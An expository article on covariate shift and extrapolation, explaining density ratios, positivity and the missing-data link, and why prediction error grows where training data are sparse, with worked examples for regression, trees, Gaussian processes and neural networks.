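# Covariate shift and extrapolation: why predictions lose accuracy when training and target samples overlap poorly

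## What is covariate shift, and when does a prediction become an extrapolation?

Covariate shift occurs when a statistical model's inputs have one distribution in the training data and another in the cases it is used to predict, while the relation between inputs and outcome is the same in both. It is common wherever outcomes are costly to record, as in medicine, education and survey research. Under covariate shift, a model can be accurate for the kind of people it was trained on but inaccurate for others, especially those with few or no counterparts in the training data.

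In Belgium, for example, only the Flemish Community opted into the financial literacy test offered in 2015 by the OECD's Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which tests 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Financial literacy scores therefore exist for 5,675 Flemish students but for none of the 3,976 Walloon students who took the general assessment. Bargagli-Stoffi, Landry and colleagues (2025), in *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning*, trained a model on the Flemish students and used it to predict the missing Walloon scores. Its inputs included home language, parents' education, school characteristics, and reading and mathematics scores, which have a correlation of about 0.8 with financial literacy in Flanders. The two groups are similar in age and gender, but mathematics scores and family wealth tend to be higher in Flanders, so students with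 lower mathematics scores and less family wealth make up a smaller share of the training data than of the Walloon sample.

The population with known outcomes, here the Flemish students, is the *source*. The population that needs predictions, here the Walloon students, is the *target*. The input variables are the *covariates* or predictors, X, and the financial literacy score is the outcome, Y. Let p_source(x) and p_target(x) stand for the densities of X in the two populations, that is, roughly, how common covariate values near x are in each. Their quotient is the *density ratio*, or importance weight:

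w(x) = p_target(x) / p_source(x)

A value of 4 means that covariates like x are four times as common in the target as in the source. The *support* of a population is the region of covariate values that it can produce. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) defines it exactly as the set of points whose every neighbourhood, however small, has positive probability. *Overlap* is the degree to which the source has probability where the target does.

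Densities are hard to estimate when there are dozens of covariates, so researchers often pool the two samples and instead estimate the probability that a case with given covariates comes from the source. Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues call this the *overlap score*. Flemish students make up 59% of the Belgian sample, so a student whose covariates are equally common in both regions has a score of 0.59 and a density ratio of 1. A score of 0.95 corresponds to a density ratio of about 0.075, so such students are about thirteen times as common in Flanders as in Wallonia.

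### Covariate, label and conditional shift

The joint distribution of covariates and outcome is the product of two factors, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x). Under covariate shift the first factor differs between the populations and the second does not:

p_source(x) ≠ p_target(x), but p_source(y | x) = p_target(y | x)

The term "covariate shift" comes from Shimodaira's *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000), a paper on sample surveys and designed experiments in which the observed covariates are distributed differently from those of the whole population. In a comment for *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Shimodaira recalled that statisticians had long discussed the phenomenon as incomplete data or selection bias, and that the new term was simply a way to give the paper a title.

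Amos Storkey's opening chapter in the same volume illustrates covariate shift with smoking. Suppose a model predicts the risk of lung cancer within five years from a person's recent smoking habits, and a public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke. The distribution of X changes, but a person with given habits still runs the same risk as before, if one ignores passive smoking and other complications, as Storkey does.

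In *label shift*, or prior probability shift, the roles of X and Y are reversed, so the distribution of Y changes while the distribution of X given Y stays the same. Storkey uses spam as an example. If a word occurs in 40% of spam messages and 4% of other mail, and half of all mail is spam, a message containing the word has a 0.91 probability of being spam. If spam falls to a tenth of all mail, that probability drops to 0.53, even though the word is as common as before within each kind of mail. Label shift therefore also changes the relation of Y to X, and a filter that learned the old proportions needs correcting.

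*Conditional shift*, which much of the literature calls concept shift, is a difference in p(y | x). Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, mention models that predict the course of Covid-19 from symptoms and imaging at hospital admission. As people got vaccinated and new variants spread, the same findings came to imply a different prognosis. A model from the first wave would be wrong about later patients even if they had the same mix of symptoms as the earlier ones.

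Authors define covariate shift and related terms differently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reserves "concept shift" for cases in which p(x) stays the same. Wan and colleagues speak of covariate shift whenever p(x) differs, whether or not p(y | x) does. They do so because, in work on sleep apnea, a group from the general population still did not give equivalent prediction performance after being matched to sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic. Some of the factors that lead a doctor to refer a patient had not been measured. Strictly, this is covariate shift combined with conditional shift, and such mixtures are probably the norm. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) attributes the popularity of the pure covariate and label shift assumptions to their intuitive appeal and computational convenience, and notes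 the criticism that neither is sufficient for common tasks. Pure covariate shift is best regarded as an idealisation that researchers have to justify in each application.

### The two assumptions behind a transported prediction

In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) set out two conditions that need defending. Let S = 1 mark a case from the source and S = 0 a case from the target.

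- *Same Y given X.* For every x that occurs in the target, p(y | x, S = 1) = p(y | x, S = 0).
- *Positivity.* For every x that occurs in the target, Pr(S = 1 | x) > 0. Every covariate pattern in the target can also occur in the source.

Without target outcomes, a researcher can check only positivity, which concerns X and S, both recorded in the two samples. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, call it testable in principle but difficult to test when there are many covariates. Most combinations of thirty variables are absent from any sample, and their absence does not prove that they cannot occur in the population. The first condition cannot be tested, because it compares source outcomes with target outcomes that nobody has. A researcher can only ask how much a violation would matter. For a yes-or-no outcome, the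 2023 paper multiplies the odds of the outcome in the target by e^η at every x and traces how the estimated error changes as η moves away from zero.

In the Belgian case, Bargagli-Stoffi and colleagues support the first condition by arguing that the regions have many similarities and common policies, so the predictors should relate to financial literacy in much the same way in both. They also tried the prediction exercise on mathematics and reading scores, which exist for both regions (weighting the Flemish students by the density ratio did not help there). This is reasonable evidence, but it concerns other outcomes, so applying it to financial literacy relies on analogy.

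The first condition, that the distribution of Y given X is the same in both populations, is meaningful only where the second, positivity, holds. Chen and Xia show that where the target's support extends beyond the source's, the source distribution of Y given X is arbitrary, because any choice is consistent with the source population. There is then no definite source distribution to compare with the target's.

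Shai Ben-David, in a comment for the 2009 volume, goes further and calls the covariate shift assumption "practically vacuous" on its own. When the space of possible inputs is much larger than the samples, hardly any target case has exactly the same covariates as a source case. One fixed labelling rule could then give every source case the label 1 and every target case the label 0, because the two samples lie in different regions. Ben-David concludes that the assumption is useful only together with a restriction on the rule, for example that it is approximately linear. The objection is sound for finite samples. Even when covariate shift holds exactly, predicting target cases from source cases requires some assumption about the shape of the relation, and the predictions depend more on that assumption the further apart the cases are.

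### The link to missing data

Statisticians know the first condition by another name, from the theory of missing data. If the two samples are pooled, the target outcomes are missing values in a single dataset. Since Rubin's work in 1976, statisticians have distinguished three mechanisms, which *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics* (2025) summarises. Values are *missing completely at random* if the chance of being missing is unrelated to any of the data. They are *missing at random* if this chance depends on the recorded data but not on the missing value itself. They are *not missing at random* if it still depends on the missing value after accounting for the recorded data.

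"Missing at random" thus means the same as "same Y given X": once the covariates are known, knowing whether a case belongs to the source or the target gives no further information about Y. Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022) prove the equivalence in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*. They call the covariate shift "explainable" because the recorded covariates account for the whole difference between the populations. For the Belgian scores, missing completely at random would mean that Flemish and Walloon students do not differ at all, which the mathematics scores contradict. Missing at random would mean that Flemish and Walloon students with the same covariates have the same expected financial literacy and the same spread around it. Missing at random does not imply positivity, which is a separate requirement.

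*Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) uses a simulated example to show how a small change in the selection mechanism can produce a different kind of shift. The task is to predict the volume of a tumour, Y, from a scan value, X, which is the sum of the tumour volume, the dose of contrast agent and some noise. If the hospital discards scans because of how they look, selection depends on X alone, and the result is covariate shift. If instead patients with a low dose are less likely to enter the dataset, the relation between X and Y changes. A high scan value can come from a large tumour or a large dose, so in a dataset full of large doses the same value points to a smaller tumour than it does elsewhere. The outcomes are not missing at random, even though nobody selected on tumour size, because the dose is not among the covariates.

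Covariate shift also arises in causal inference. The outcome without a drug is missing for every patient who received it. *Minimum Wasserstein distance estimator under covariate shift* (2026) notes that under unconfoundedness, the standard assumption that treated and untreated patients with the same covariates are comparable, these outcomes are missing at random and estimating treatment effects becomes a covariate shift problem. This is why the two fields share methods and vocabulary, including the term "positivity", which comes from epidemiology.

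### Dense coverage, thin coverage and no coverage

Positivity only distinguishes patterns that the source can produce from patterns that it cannot. The accuracy of a prediction depends just as much on how many source cases are near the new case.

A Walloon student with middling scores and an ordinary family background resembles hundreds of Flemish students. Coverage is dense here, and those students' outcomes determine the prediction, so any sensible model will give about the same one. A student with a rare combination of home language, type of school and test scores may have only two or three Flemish counterparts. Their scores depend a good deal on chance, so the prediction also has to draw on less similar students, and how it does so depends on the form of the model. Coverage is thin here, though a larger Flemish sample would improve it.

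A larger sample from the same source does not help with predictions outside the support of the training data. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts heart failure from sex and other features, after training on a dataset that contains only men. More data on men will not show how the risk differs for women, and reweighting cannot help because the dataset has no women to reweight. The model will still output predictions for women. *Transportability without positivity* (2023) reviews the two common responses. The first is to restrict the target to the region that the source covers, which leaves the question unanswered for everyone else. The second is to drop the covariates that cause the gap (here, sex), which is safe only if they matter little for the result.

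A prediction is an *extrapolation* when source cases near the point are absent or too sparse to determine the answer, so the model's form determines it. By this definition, extrapolation begins inside the support, where source cases become sparse. Some authors reserve the word for points outside the convex hull of the training cases, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The boundary is not sharp, and its location depends on the sample size, the noise in the outcome and how quickly the outcome changes with x. The density ratio w(x) is not enough to identify extrapolation, because it compares two populations and does not count cases. Where both populations are sparse, w(x) can be close to 1 even with almost no source cases nearby.

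Cross-validation, the usual check on a model, does not reveal any of this because it tests the model only on cases from the source sample. It splits that sample into parts, trains the model on all but one, measures the error on the part left out, and repeats this until each part has been left out once. The average error therefore weights each region by its share of the source sample.

If r(x) is the model's expected error at x, cross-validation estimates the average of r(x) over p_source, while the user needs the average over p_target. The two differ whenever r(x) varies with covariates whose distribution has shifted. Steingrimsson and colleagues call such covariates "prediction error modifiers" and stress that the difference can go in either direction. If the target has mostly easy cases, the error there will be smaller than the cross-validation estimate. Testing on an independently collected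 dataset is a better check, but Dockès and colleagues point out that this dataset may have the same gaps. For example, if severely ill patients are hard to recruit, they will be scarce in every study.

### An example with one predictor

The smallest case that shows these distinctions has a single covariate. In the source, X has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target it has a normal distribution with mean m and variance 1, where m is 1, 2 or 3, and the distribution of Y given X is the same in both. The normalising constants cancel in the density ratio, which leaves the difference of two exponents, −(x − m)²/2 + x²/2, so that

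w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2)

The ratio equals 1 at x = m/2, halfway between the two means, and grows exponentially to the right of it.

A normal density is positive everywhere, so for every m the support of both populations is the whole real line, w(x) is finite at every point, and positivity holds. But when m = 3, half of the target population lies above x = 3, where a source sample of ordinary size contains few cases or none. Most predictions for this target are therefore extrapolations, even though both assumptions are satisfied.

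## Why does error rise where training data are thin?

A simple formula for the gap between a model's cross-validated error and its error on the target shows that distance from the training data does not by itself make predictions less accurate.

### The accuracy gap as a covariance

Multiplying the source density by the density ratio w(x) gives the target density. To average any quantity over the target, one can therefore average w(x) times that quantity over the source. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state the condition for this: the target must have no probability where the source has none. Under covariate shift, the model's expected error at x, r(x), is also the same function in both populations, because Y has the same distribution at each x. Together these give

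target error = E_source[w(X) r(X)]

The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance. Over the source, w(X) has mean 1, because the target density integrates to 1. Hence

target error = source error + Cov_source(w(X), r(X))

The covariance is positive if the model errs more at covariate values that are more common in the target than in the source. It is zero if the model errs equally everywhere, however much the populations differ. If it is negative, the model is more accurate on the target than on the source.

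Survey statisticians use almost the same formula for nonresponse. Bethlehem (2020), in *Working with Response Probabilities*, gives the approximate difference between the mean among respondents and the mean in the population as

R × S_ρ × S_Y / ρ̄

Here ρ is a person's probability of responding, ρ̄ is its mean, S_ρ and S_Y are the standard deviations of ρ and of the outcome, and R is the correlation between the two. The respondents are the source and the population is the target. The bias is zero if everyone is equally likely to respond, or if the probability of responding is uncorrelated with the outcome. The formula does not include sample size. A Dutch web survey open to anyone drew about 170,000 people from an adult population of 12.8 million, and Bethlehem calculates that its mean could be off by as much as 8.6 standard deviations of the outcome. For a probability sample with a 60% response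 rate, the maximum is 0.8 standard deviations.

The covariance can be positive even for a perfect model, if outcomes are noisier where the target is concentrated. For squared error, r(x) is the noise variance at x plus the squared difference between the prediction and the true mean of Y at x, and a perfect model removes only the second term. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts employment from census data with 70% accuracy in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% in Maryland. Accuracy might be lower in Maryland because more people there have employment that is hard to predict in either state, or because more people there are of kinds that are rare in West Virginia.

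To separate these explanations, Cai and colleagues construct a shared distribution, proportional to p_source p_target / (p_source + p_target), which is high only where both populations are dense. The change in error from the source to the shared distribution reflects cases that are harder but familiar, and the change from the shared distribution to the target reflects cases that are rare or new. Comparing source and target errors on the shared distribution isolates conditional shift, a change in the outcome given the same inputs. Under pure covariate shift this difference is zero, and the other two changes add up to the covariance, over the source, between the error and the density ratio p_target / p_source. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that the line between "harder" and "rarer" is somewhat arbitrary.

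The noise is the same for every model, so training can influence only the part of r(x) that comes from the distance between the prediction and the true mean. *Causally-Aware Information Bottleneck for Domain Adaptation* (2026) gives a general upper limit on the average squared distance over the target, which is the average over the source multiplied by the largest value of w(x). In the running example, with source mean 0 and target mean m, the ratio w(x) = exp(mx − m²/2) has no largest value, so the limit is infinite whether m is 1 or 3. The actual loss depends on why the prediction is wrong. The model may have the wrong form, its parameters may be imprecise, or the source may have no cases in the region.

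### Misspecification: the best line depends on where the cases are

Suppose Y = X² exactly and an analyst fits a straight line. In the source, X has mean 0 and variance 1, and X and X² are uncorrelated. The best-fitting line is therefore flat, at the mean of X², which is 1. Its mean squared error is the variance of X², which is 2.

For the target, write X = m + Z, where Z has a standard normal distribution. The flat line's error is then

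X² − 1 = m² + 2mZ + (Z² − 1)

The three terms are uncorrelated and the last two have mean zero, so the mean squared error is the sum of their mean squares:

m⁴ + 4m² + 2

That is 7 for m = 1, 34 for m = 2 and 119 for m = 3. Yet a straight line can fit the target as well as the source. The line y = 2mx + 1 − m² crosses the curve at x = m − 1 and x = m + 1, one standard deviation either side of the target's mean. Its error on the target is Z² − 1, whose mean square is again 2. But fitting a line to the source cases gives a different line.

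*Assumption Lean Regression* (Berk, Buja and colleagues, 2018) illustrates how easily this escapes notice. Suppose that income depends on education along the same curve for men and women, but their education levels differ. An analyst who fits a straight line to each group will find different slopes and may conclude that education pays off differently for men and women, although the groups differ only in where they lie on the curve. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines a fitted quantity, such as a slope, as well-specified if it does not depend on the distribution of the predictors. The slope in the earlier example is 0 for the source and 2m for the target, so it is misspecified. If the true relationship were a straight line, every distribution of X would give the same slope.

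A misspecified model can have a lower error on the target than on the source. The flat line crosses the curve at x = 1, so its predictions are accurate near that point. If the target's mean stayed at 1 but its standard deviation were 0.5 instead of 1, the mean squared error would be 1.19, compared with 2 on the source. The covariance would be negative because relatively few target points would fall where the line's error is large.

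A model can fit the target poorly even when its error is lower there than on the source. *Stratified Learning* (Autenrieth, 2021) restates an example from Shimodaira (2000) in which Y = −X + X³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. X has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both populations, with a mean of 0.5 in the source and 0.2 in the target. These figures imply that the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.5 for the source and −0.13 for the target. The source line has a mean squared error of about 0.47 on the source and 0.34 on the target, but the best line for the target would have an error of only 0.23 there. Comparing source and target error therefore shows whether the model does worse on the new population, but not how much better a model of the same form could do there.

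Dockès and colleagues argue against relying on simple models as a safeguard against covariate shift. In a simulation, they trained two classifiers to distinguish patients from healthy people and then applied them to an older population. The flexible classifier generalised well because it had learned the right boundary for both young and old, while the one restricted to a straight boundary generalised poorly. They also predicted smoking from the records of 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large health study. A flexible model outperformed a linear one with or without a shift in age, though both did better when trained on the population they were tested on. Flexibility helps if the training sample has enough cases to determine the more complicated form.

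### Estimation variance: errors in the slope grow with distance

Now suppose that the truth is a straight line plus noise of variance 1, so the fitted line has the right form. With n source cases, the estimated intercept and slope each have a variance of about 1/n, and they are nearly uncorrelated because the source is centred at 0. An error in the slope counts in proportion to x, so the prediction at x has a variance of about

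(1 + x²) / n

In the target, X² has mean 1 + m². The expected excess error, that is, the error beyond the unavoidable noise, is therefore about

(2 + m²) / n

The error from estimating the line is 2/n without a shift and 6/n with m = 2. It only triples, even though half of the target lies above x = 2, where the source has just 2.3% of its cases. For n = 100, the total mean squared error rises from 1.02 to 1.06, an increase few people would notice. The increase is small because the model assumes a straight line, so the many cases around 0 determine the prediction at 3.

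The quantity (1 + x²)/n is the *leverage* of the point x. In general, if h(x) is the vector of terms in the regression, here (1, x), and H is the matrix with one such row for each training case, the leverage is h(x)ᵀ(HᵀH)⁻¹h(x). The variance of the prediction is the leverage times the noise variance. Leverage depends only on the predictors, so an analyst can calculate it for a target case without knowing the outcome. The average leverage of the training cases is the number of coefficients divided by n, which is 2/n here. A case at x = 3 has a leverage of about 10/n. But leverage measures the error only if the regression has the right form. In the x² example, the leverage at x = 3 shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but the flat line is still off by 8 there.

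A source that differs from the target can improve the estimate. If the source had variance 4 instead of 1, its cases would determine the slope more precisely, and the excess error on an unshifted target would be about 1.25/n instead of 2/n. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) cites earlier work in which a mismatch improves the generalisation of certain fixed learning methods. It also proves the stronger result that a class of functions can be learnable from some training distribution but not from the test distribution itself.

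Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, extend the calculation to a wide range of well-specified models. They use the *Fisher information*, the expected curvature of the negative log-likelihood as the parameters vary. If the curvature is strong in some direction, small changes in the parameters fit the data visibly worse, so the data determine that direction precisely. Let I_S be the Fisher information when X comes from the source and I_T when it comes from the target. The excess error of the ordinary, unweighted maximum likelihood fit is then of the order of

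Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

where Tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The factor I_S⁻¹/n is roughly the variance of the estimated parameters, and I_T measures how much errors in those parameters matter for target predictions. For a straight line with noise variance 1, the information is the average of h(X)h(X)ᵀ. In the running example that makes I_S the identity matrix, while I_T has 1 and 1 + m² on its diagonal, so the trace is 2 + m², as before.

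By the formula, estimation variance can become large when the source hardly varies in a direction that matters for the target. For example, a predictor with mean 0 in both populations but a standard deviation of 0.1 in the source and 1 in the target contributes 100 to the trace, instead of 1 without a shift. A shift in the means can increase the trace much less. With d predictors of variance 1 and no intercept, the trace is d plus the sum of the squared shifts, so moving each of 50 predictors by one standard deviation only doubles it, from 50 to 100.

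Ge and colleagues prove an upper bound for maximum likelihood and a lower bound of Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/(50n) on the worst-case expected excess error of any method. The upper bound has an extra logarithmic factor. Neither bound requires w(x) to have a largest value, but both require n to exceed a threshold. For linear regression, the threshold in the upper bound grows from the order of d to the order of d³ as the mean shift becomes large. With 50 predictors, that is an increase from 50 to 125,000, ignoring constant factors.

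The same shift increases error more when the regression has more terms. If the regression also includes x², the same trace calculation gives an expected excess error of about 3/n without a shift and 23/n for m = 2. Adding x³ raises these to about 4/n and 71/n. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which even an excellent fit in the sampled region can leave small discrepancies that grow greatly outside it.

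| Target mean m | Truth x², straight-line fit: error with unlimited data | Truth a line, straight-line fit: excess error × n | Truth x², quadratic fit: excess error × n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 34 | 6 | 23 |
| 3 | 119 | 11 | 70.5 |

The two columns on the right assume noise of variance 1 and a reasonably large n. For the x² relation with m = 2 and 100 source cases, adding the quadratic term removes an error of 34 and introduces an excess error of about 0.23. The best straight line for the target would remove only 32 of that 34. The improvement from the quadratic term depends on knowing that the missing term is x².

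### No support: nothing in the data decides

Suppose next that the source produces only values of x between −1 and 1, while the target extends to 2. The covariance identity no longer holds, because the target error now includes error at values of x that the source never produces.

That error can be arbitrarily large. For example, the true function could be x² everywhere, or it could be x² up to x = 1 and x² + c(x − 1)² beyond it, where c is any number. The two functions agree at every point where the source can have a case, so any source dataset is equally probable under both. At x = 2 they differ by c, so any prediction there is wrong by at least |c|/2 under one of them, however large c is.

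Only an assumption about the shape of the relation can determine its values outside the support, the range of inputs that the training data cover. According to *A causal framework for distribution generalization* (2020), the assumption must ensure that a function's values on the support determine its values everywhere else. Weighted sums of a fixed set of known terms meet this requirement if no term equals a weighted sum of the others on the support. So do differentiable functions that continue as straight lines outside the support.

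*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) sorts the usual assumptions for extrapolation into three groups. Parametric assumptions fix one formula for the whole range, functional constraints assume that a property such as monotonicity, periodicity or smoothness also holds beyond the training data, and mechanistic assumptions rely on a physical or causal model. The paper proposes a functional constraint under which a chosen derivative of the function is no more extreme outside the support of the training data than inside it. This constraint gives a range of possible values instead of a single one.

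Suppose we know x² exactly on the interval from −1 to 1 and want to bound its value at x = 2. The slope lies between −2 and 2 on the interval. If we assume it stays within those limits, the value at x = 2 must lie between −1 and 3. The true value, 4, is outside this range because the slope keeps rising beyond the interval. If we instead assume that the second derivative stays at 2, its value throughout the interval, the bounds coincide at exactly 4. Both assumptions sound reasonable, and we cannot tell from the source data which of them holds beyond x = 1.

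Very strong smoothness can make extrapolation succeed without a known formula. For example, if two holomorphic functions (those with a convergent power series around every point, including complex ones) agree on an interval, they agree wherever both are defined. This guarantee requires exact values, but real data have limited precision. The function x²⁰/1000 never exceeds 0.001 between −1 and 1, but it is about 1,049 at x = 2. If the source data lie between −1 and 1, most samples would be too imprecise to show whether the true function includes this term, and leaving it out would cause large errors for targets near x = 2.

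Adcock, Brugiapaglia and Wang (2026), in *Into the danger zone*, avoid this difficulty by also limiting the size of the functions in advance. They study functions of many variables, with training points spread uniformly over a cube. If the function is smooth enough, and increasingly smooth in its later variables, the error in a larger box falls as a power of the number of training cases. This holds for every target distribution within the box, even one entirely outside the cube, but the further the box extends, the smoother the function has to be. In an experiment with a formula for the weight of an aircraft wing, a neural network's error outside the training distribution fell as the sample grew, though more slowly than the error inside. Many solutions of differential equations have this kind of smoothness, but it would be a much bolder assumption for exam scores or the course of a disease.

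### What more source data can change

Of the three causes, more source data reliably removes only estimation variance. With a correctly specified line and m = 2, 300 source cases give the same excess error as 100 cases without a shift, and 10,000 source cases reduce the excess error to 0.0006.

For the straight line fitted to x², the error at m = 2 approaches 34 as n grows, while cross-validation gives an increasingly precise estimate of the source error, 2. Reducing the target error requires either a different form or a fit that gives more weight to source cases resembling the target, which moves the line towards the best one for the target. A larger sample can help indirectly, because it allows a more flexible form. The bias then falls at a rate that depends on how smooth the relation is and how many predictors it has, but the variance rises.

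Even a flexible model fitted to unlimited source data won't predict reliably in regions where the source distribution has no support. Improving predictions there requires outcome data from those regions or a justified assumption about how outcomes behave in them.

Thin coverage lies between these cases. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that estimation without a fixed form becomes difficult wherever observations are few. In the running example with m = 3, about 16% of the target lies above x = 4. A source sample of 1,000 has an expected 0.03 observations there, so for a flexible model the region is effectively outside the support. A sample of a million would have about 32.

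## What do different kinds of model predict beyond their training data?

Two models can fit the same training data almost equally well and still predict very different values outside its range. Suppose the true relation is y = x², the training inputs are evenly spaced between −3 and 3, and the new case has x = 5. Its true value is 25, but no training case has a true value above 9.

### Regression, trees and Gaussian processes

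Regression models apply their fitted formula beyond the training data. The best straight line for these data is flat at 3, the average of x² over the interval, so it predicts 3 at x = 5. A quadratic regression has the right form, so its prediction at x = 5 is correct on average. With 100 training cases and noise of variance 1, that prediction has a standard deviation of about 0.9.

Each unnecessary higher power again makes the prediction more variable, roughly tripling its standard deviation at x = 5, to 2.6 for a cubic, 7.6 for degree four and 22 for degree five. Within the training range, the degree-five polynomial has an expected squared error of about 1.06, against 1.03 for the quadratic. Cross-validation would hardly distinguish the two, although the degree-five polynomial's standard deviation at x = 5 is about 25 times the quadratic's.

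A regression tree divides the predictor values into boxes called leaves and predicts the average training outcome in each. The outermost leaf has no outer edge, so its average applies to every case beyond the data. If that leaf contains the five largest of 100 evenly spaced inputs, the tree predicts 8.3 at both x = 5 and x = 50. A random forest averages many trees, so its predictions also become constant beyond the data. They can never exceed the largest training outcome, and prediction intervals built from the outcomes in the leaves have the same limit. Boosted trees, such as XGBoost's, add up many small trees, and the sum also stops changing after the last split. With several predictors, the prediction still varies with those that remain within their training range.

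A Gaussian process treats the unknown function as random. It has a prior mean, usually zero, and a kernel, which sets how strongly the function's values at two points are correlated. With the common kernels, this correlation fades with distance, so far from the data the prediction returns to the prior mean. For example, let the correlation at distance d be exp(−d²/2), and suppose for simplicity that the data determine only the value 9 and the slope 6 at x = 3. At distance d beyond that point, the prediction is

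(9 + 6d) exp(−d²/2)

The prediction is 2.8 at x = 5 and 0.01 at x = 7. If the correlation extends three times as far, the prediction is 16.8 at x = 5 and returns to zero further out.

The model's predictive variance grows at the same time, but only up to the prior variance, which analysts usually estimate from the training data. In *TabPFN*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2025) fitted Gaussian processes to noisy values of x² for x between −1 and 1 and predicted as far as 4.5 in both directions. With 31 training cases, the nominal 95% intervals contained only 8% of the outcomes outside the training range.

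### ReLU networks continue in straight lines

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum and applies a fixed non-linear activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer, each hidden unit adds at most one kink to the prediction, and beyond the last kink the prediction is a straight line. *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) uses the same x² example. The curve has a slope of about 6 near x = 3, so the network continues roughly as 6x − 9. The error is about 4 at x = 5, where the network predicts about 21, and grows to about 49 at x = 10.

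Every ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its predictions eventually become linear along any ray from the origin. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved how quickly this happens for an extremely wide network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on squared error. At the point tv on a ray with direction v, the slope of the prediction along the ray is within ε of its limiting value once t is of the order of 1/ε.

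In their experiments, the networks became linear almost immediately outside the training range. Straight lines fitted to the predictions there always explained more than 99% of the variation, across networks of different depths and widths. They failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. The networks did well on linear functions and, with suitable settings, on the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every ray from the origin.

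A ReLU network needs suitable training data to extrapolate even a linear function. Xu and colleagues proved that the network converges to the true linear function as the sample grows if the support of the training data contains a connected region that every ray from the origin meets, such as a cube around the origin. Linear regression needs only enough variation to determine its coefficients, but a ReLU network can fit functions that bend, so it also needs data showing that the function is straight in every direction. When the researchers held one input constant in the training data or restricted some inputs to one sign, the extrapolation error was much larger. They suggest that misleading correlations do harm in the same way, because some combinations of features are missing, as when a collection of photographs shows camels only in deserts.

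A network that can express the true relation can still extrapolate poorly if the training data do not determine that relation, as Rocha and colleagues illustrate. A ReLU network trained on both sides of zero extrapolates |x| almost perfectly. It could also express a zigzag with 50 teeth, but training data that cover only three teeth do not determine the other 47.

### Smooth activations and normalisation

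The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers only ReLU networks. The older activations tanh and sigmoid level off for large inputs, and *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that networks built from them approach constants exponentially fast. These constants can differ from the values at the edges of the data. When Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, its predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, well above 9, the value of x² at ±3, because some units were still far from their limits at the edges of the data.

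A model that fits its training data well may still not extrapolate well. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) tested three networks that were trained on the first two years of soil settlement under a load and then used to predict settlement up to year ten. All three fitted the training period with a typical error of 2 to 3 mm. After year two, the ReLU network's predictions grew linearly, while those of the tanh and sigmoid networks flattened too early. Soil mechanics predicts a gradual exponential approach to a final value, which none of the networks reproduced.

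GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, is standard in transformers, the architecture behind most language models. A single GELU unit grows on one side and fades to zero on the other, but Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 GELU networks of various sizes grew on both sides. In their 64-unit network for x², the 34 units with positive input weights produced the growth on the right, and the 30 with negative weights produced it on the left. The slope approached 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left, so at x = 200 the network predicted about 1,100, whereas the true value is 40,000. Between −6 and 6, however, the GELU network followed the parabola more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did.

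*Hadamard product in deep learning* (Chrysos, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviews networks that can continue a curve beyond their training data because they multiply the outputs of layers with one another. When these networks are very wide, they extrapolate along a ray as polynomials, and the architecture sets the maximum degree. As in polynomial regression, a higher degree than necessary can make extrapolation worse. Xu and colleagues found that networks with a squared activation extrapolated a quadratic function well with two layers but not with four.

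Layer normalisation, which many modern networks already contain, can stop the growth. It rescales the values within a layer to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which removes most of the information about the size of the input. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) analyses its effect using the known result that a very wide network, trained to convergence and averaged over its random starting weights, predicts the same values as a Gaussian process with a particular kernel. For a ReLU network without normalisation, that kernel grows with the size of the inputs, and some training sets lead to unbounded predictions. With one normalised layer anywhere in the network, the kernel and the average prediction stay bounded for every training set. The paper extends this result to nearly all popular activations, including GELU.

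Bounded predictions are not necessarily accurate. In a test on a quadratic function, the normalised networks' predictions soon levelled off, while the ordinary network's continued the local trend, which was closer to the truth. On real data, the normalised networks did better. Ziomek and colleagues trained models to predict a structural property of proteins with a small surface area and tested them on larger ones. On small proteins, all the models explained between 58% and 61% of the variance. On large ones, the normalised networks explained 50%, an ordinary ReLU network 31% and XGBoost 27%. XGBoost's predictions are also bounded, so boundedness alone cannot explain the normalised networks' advantage.

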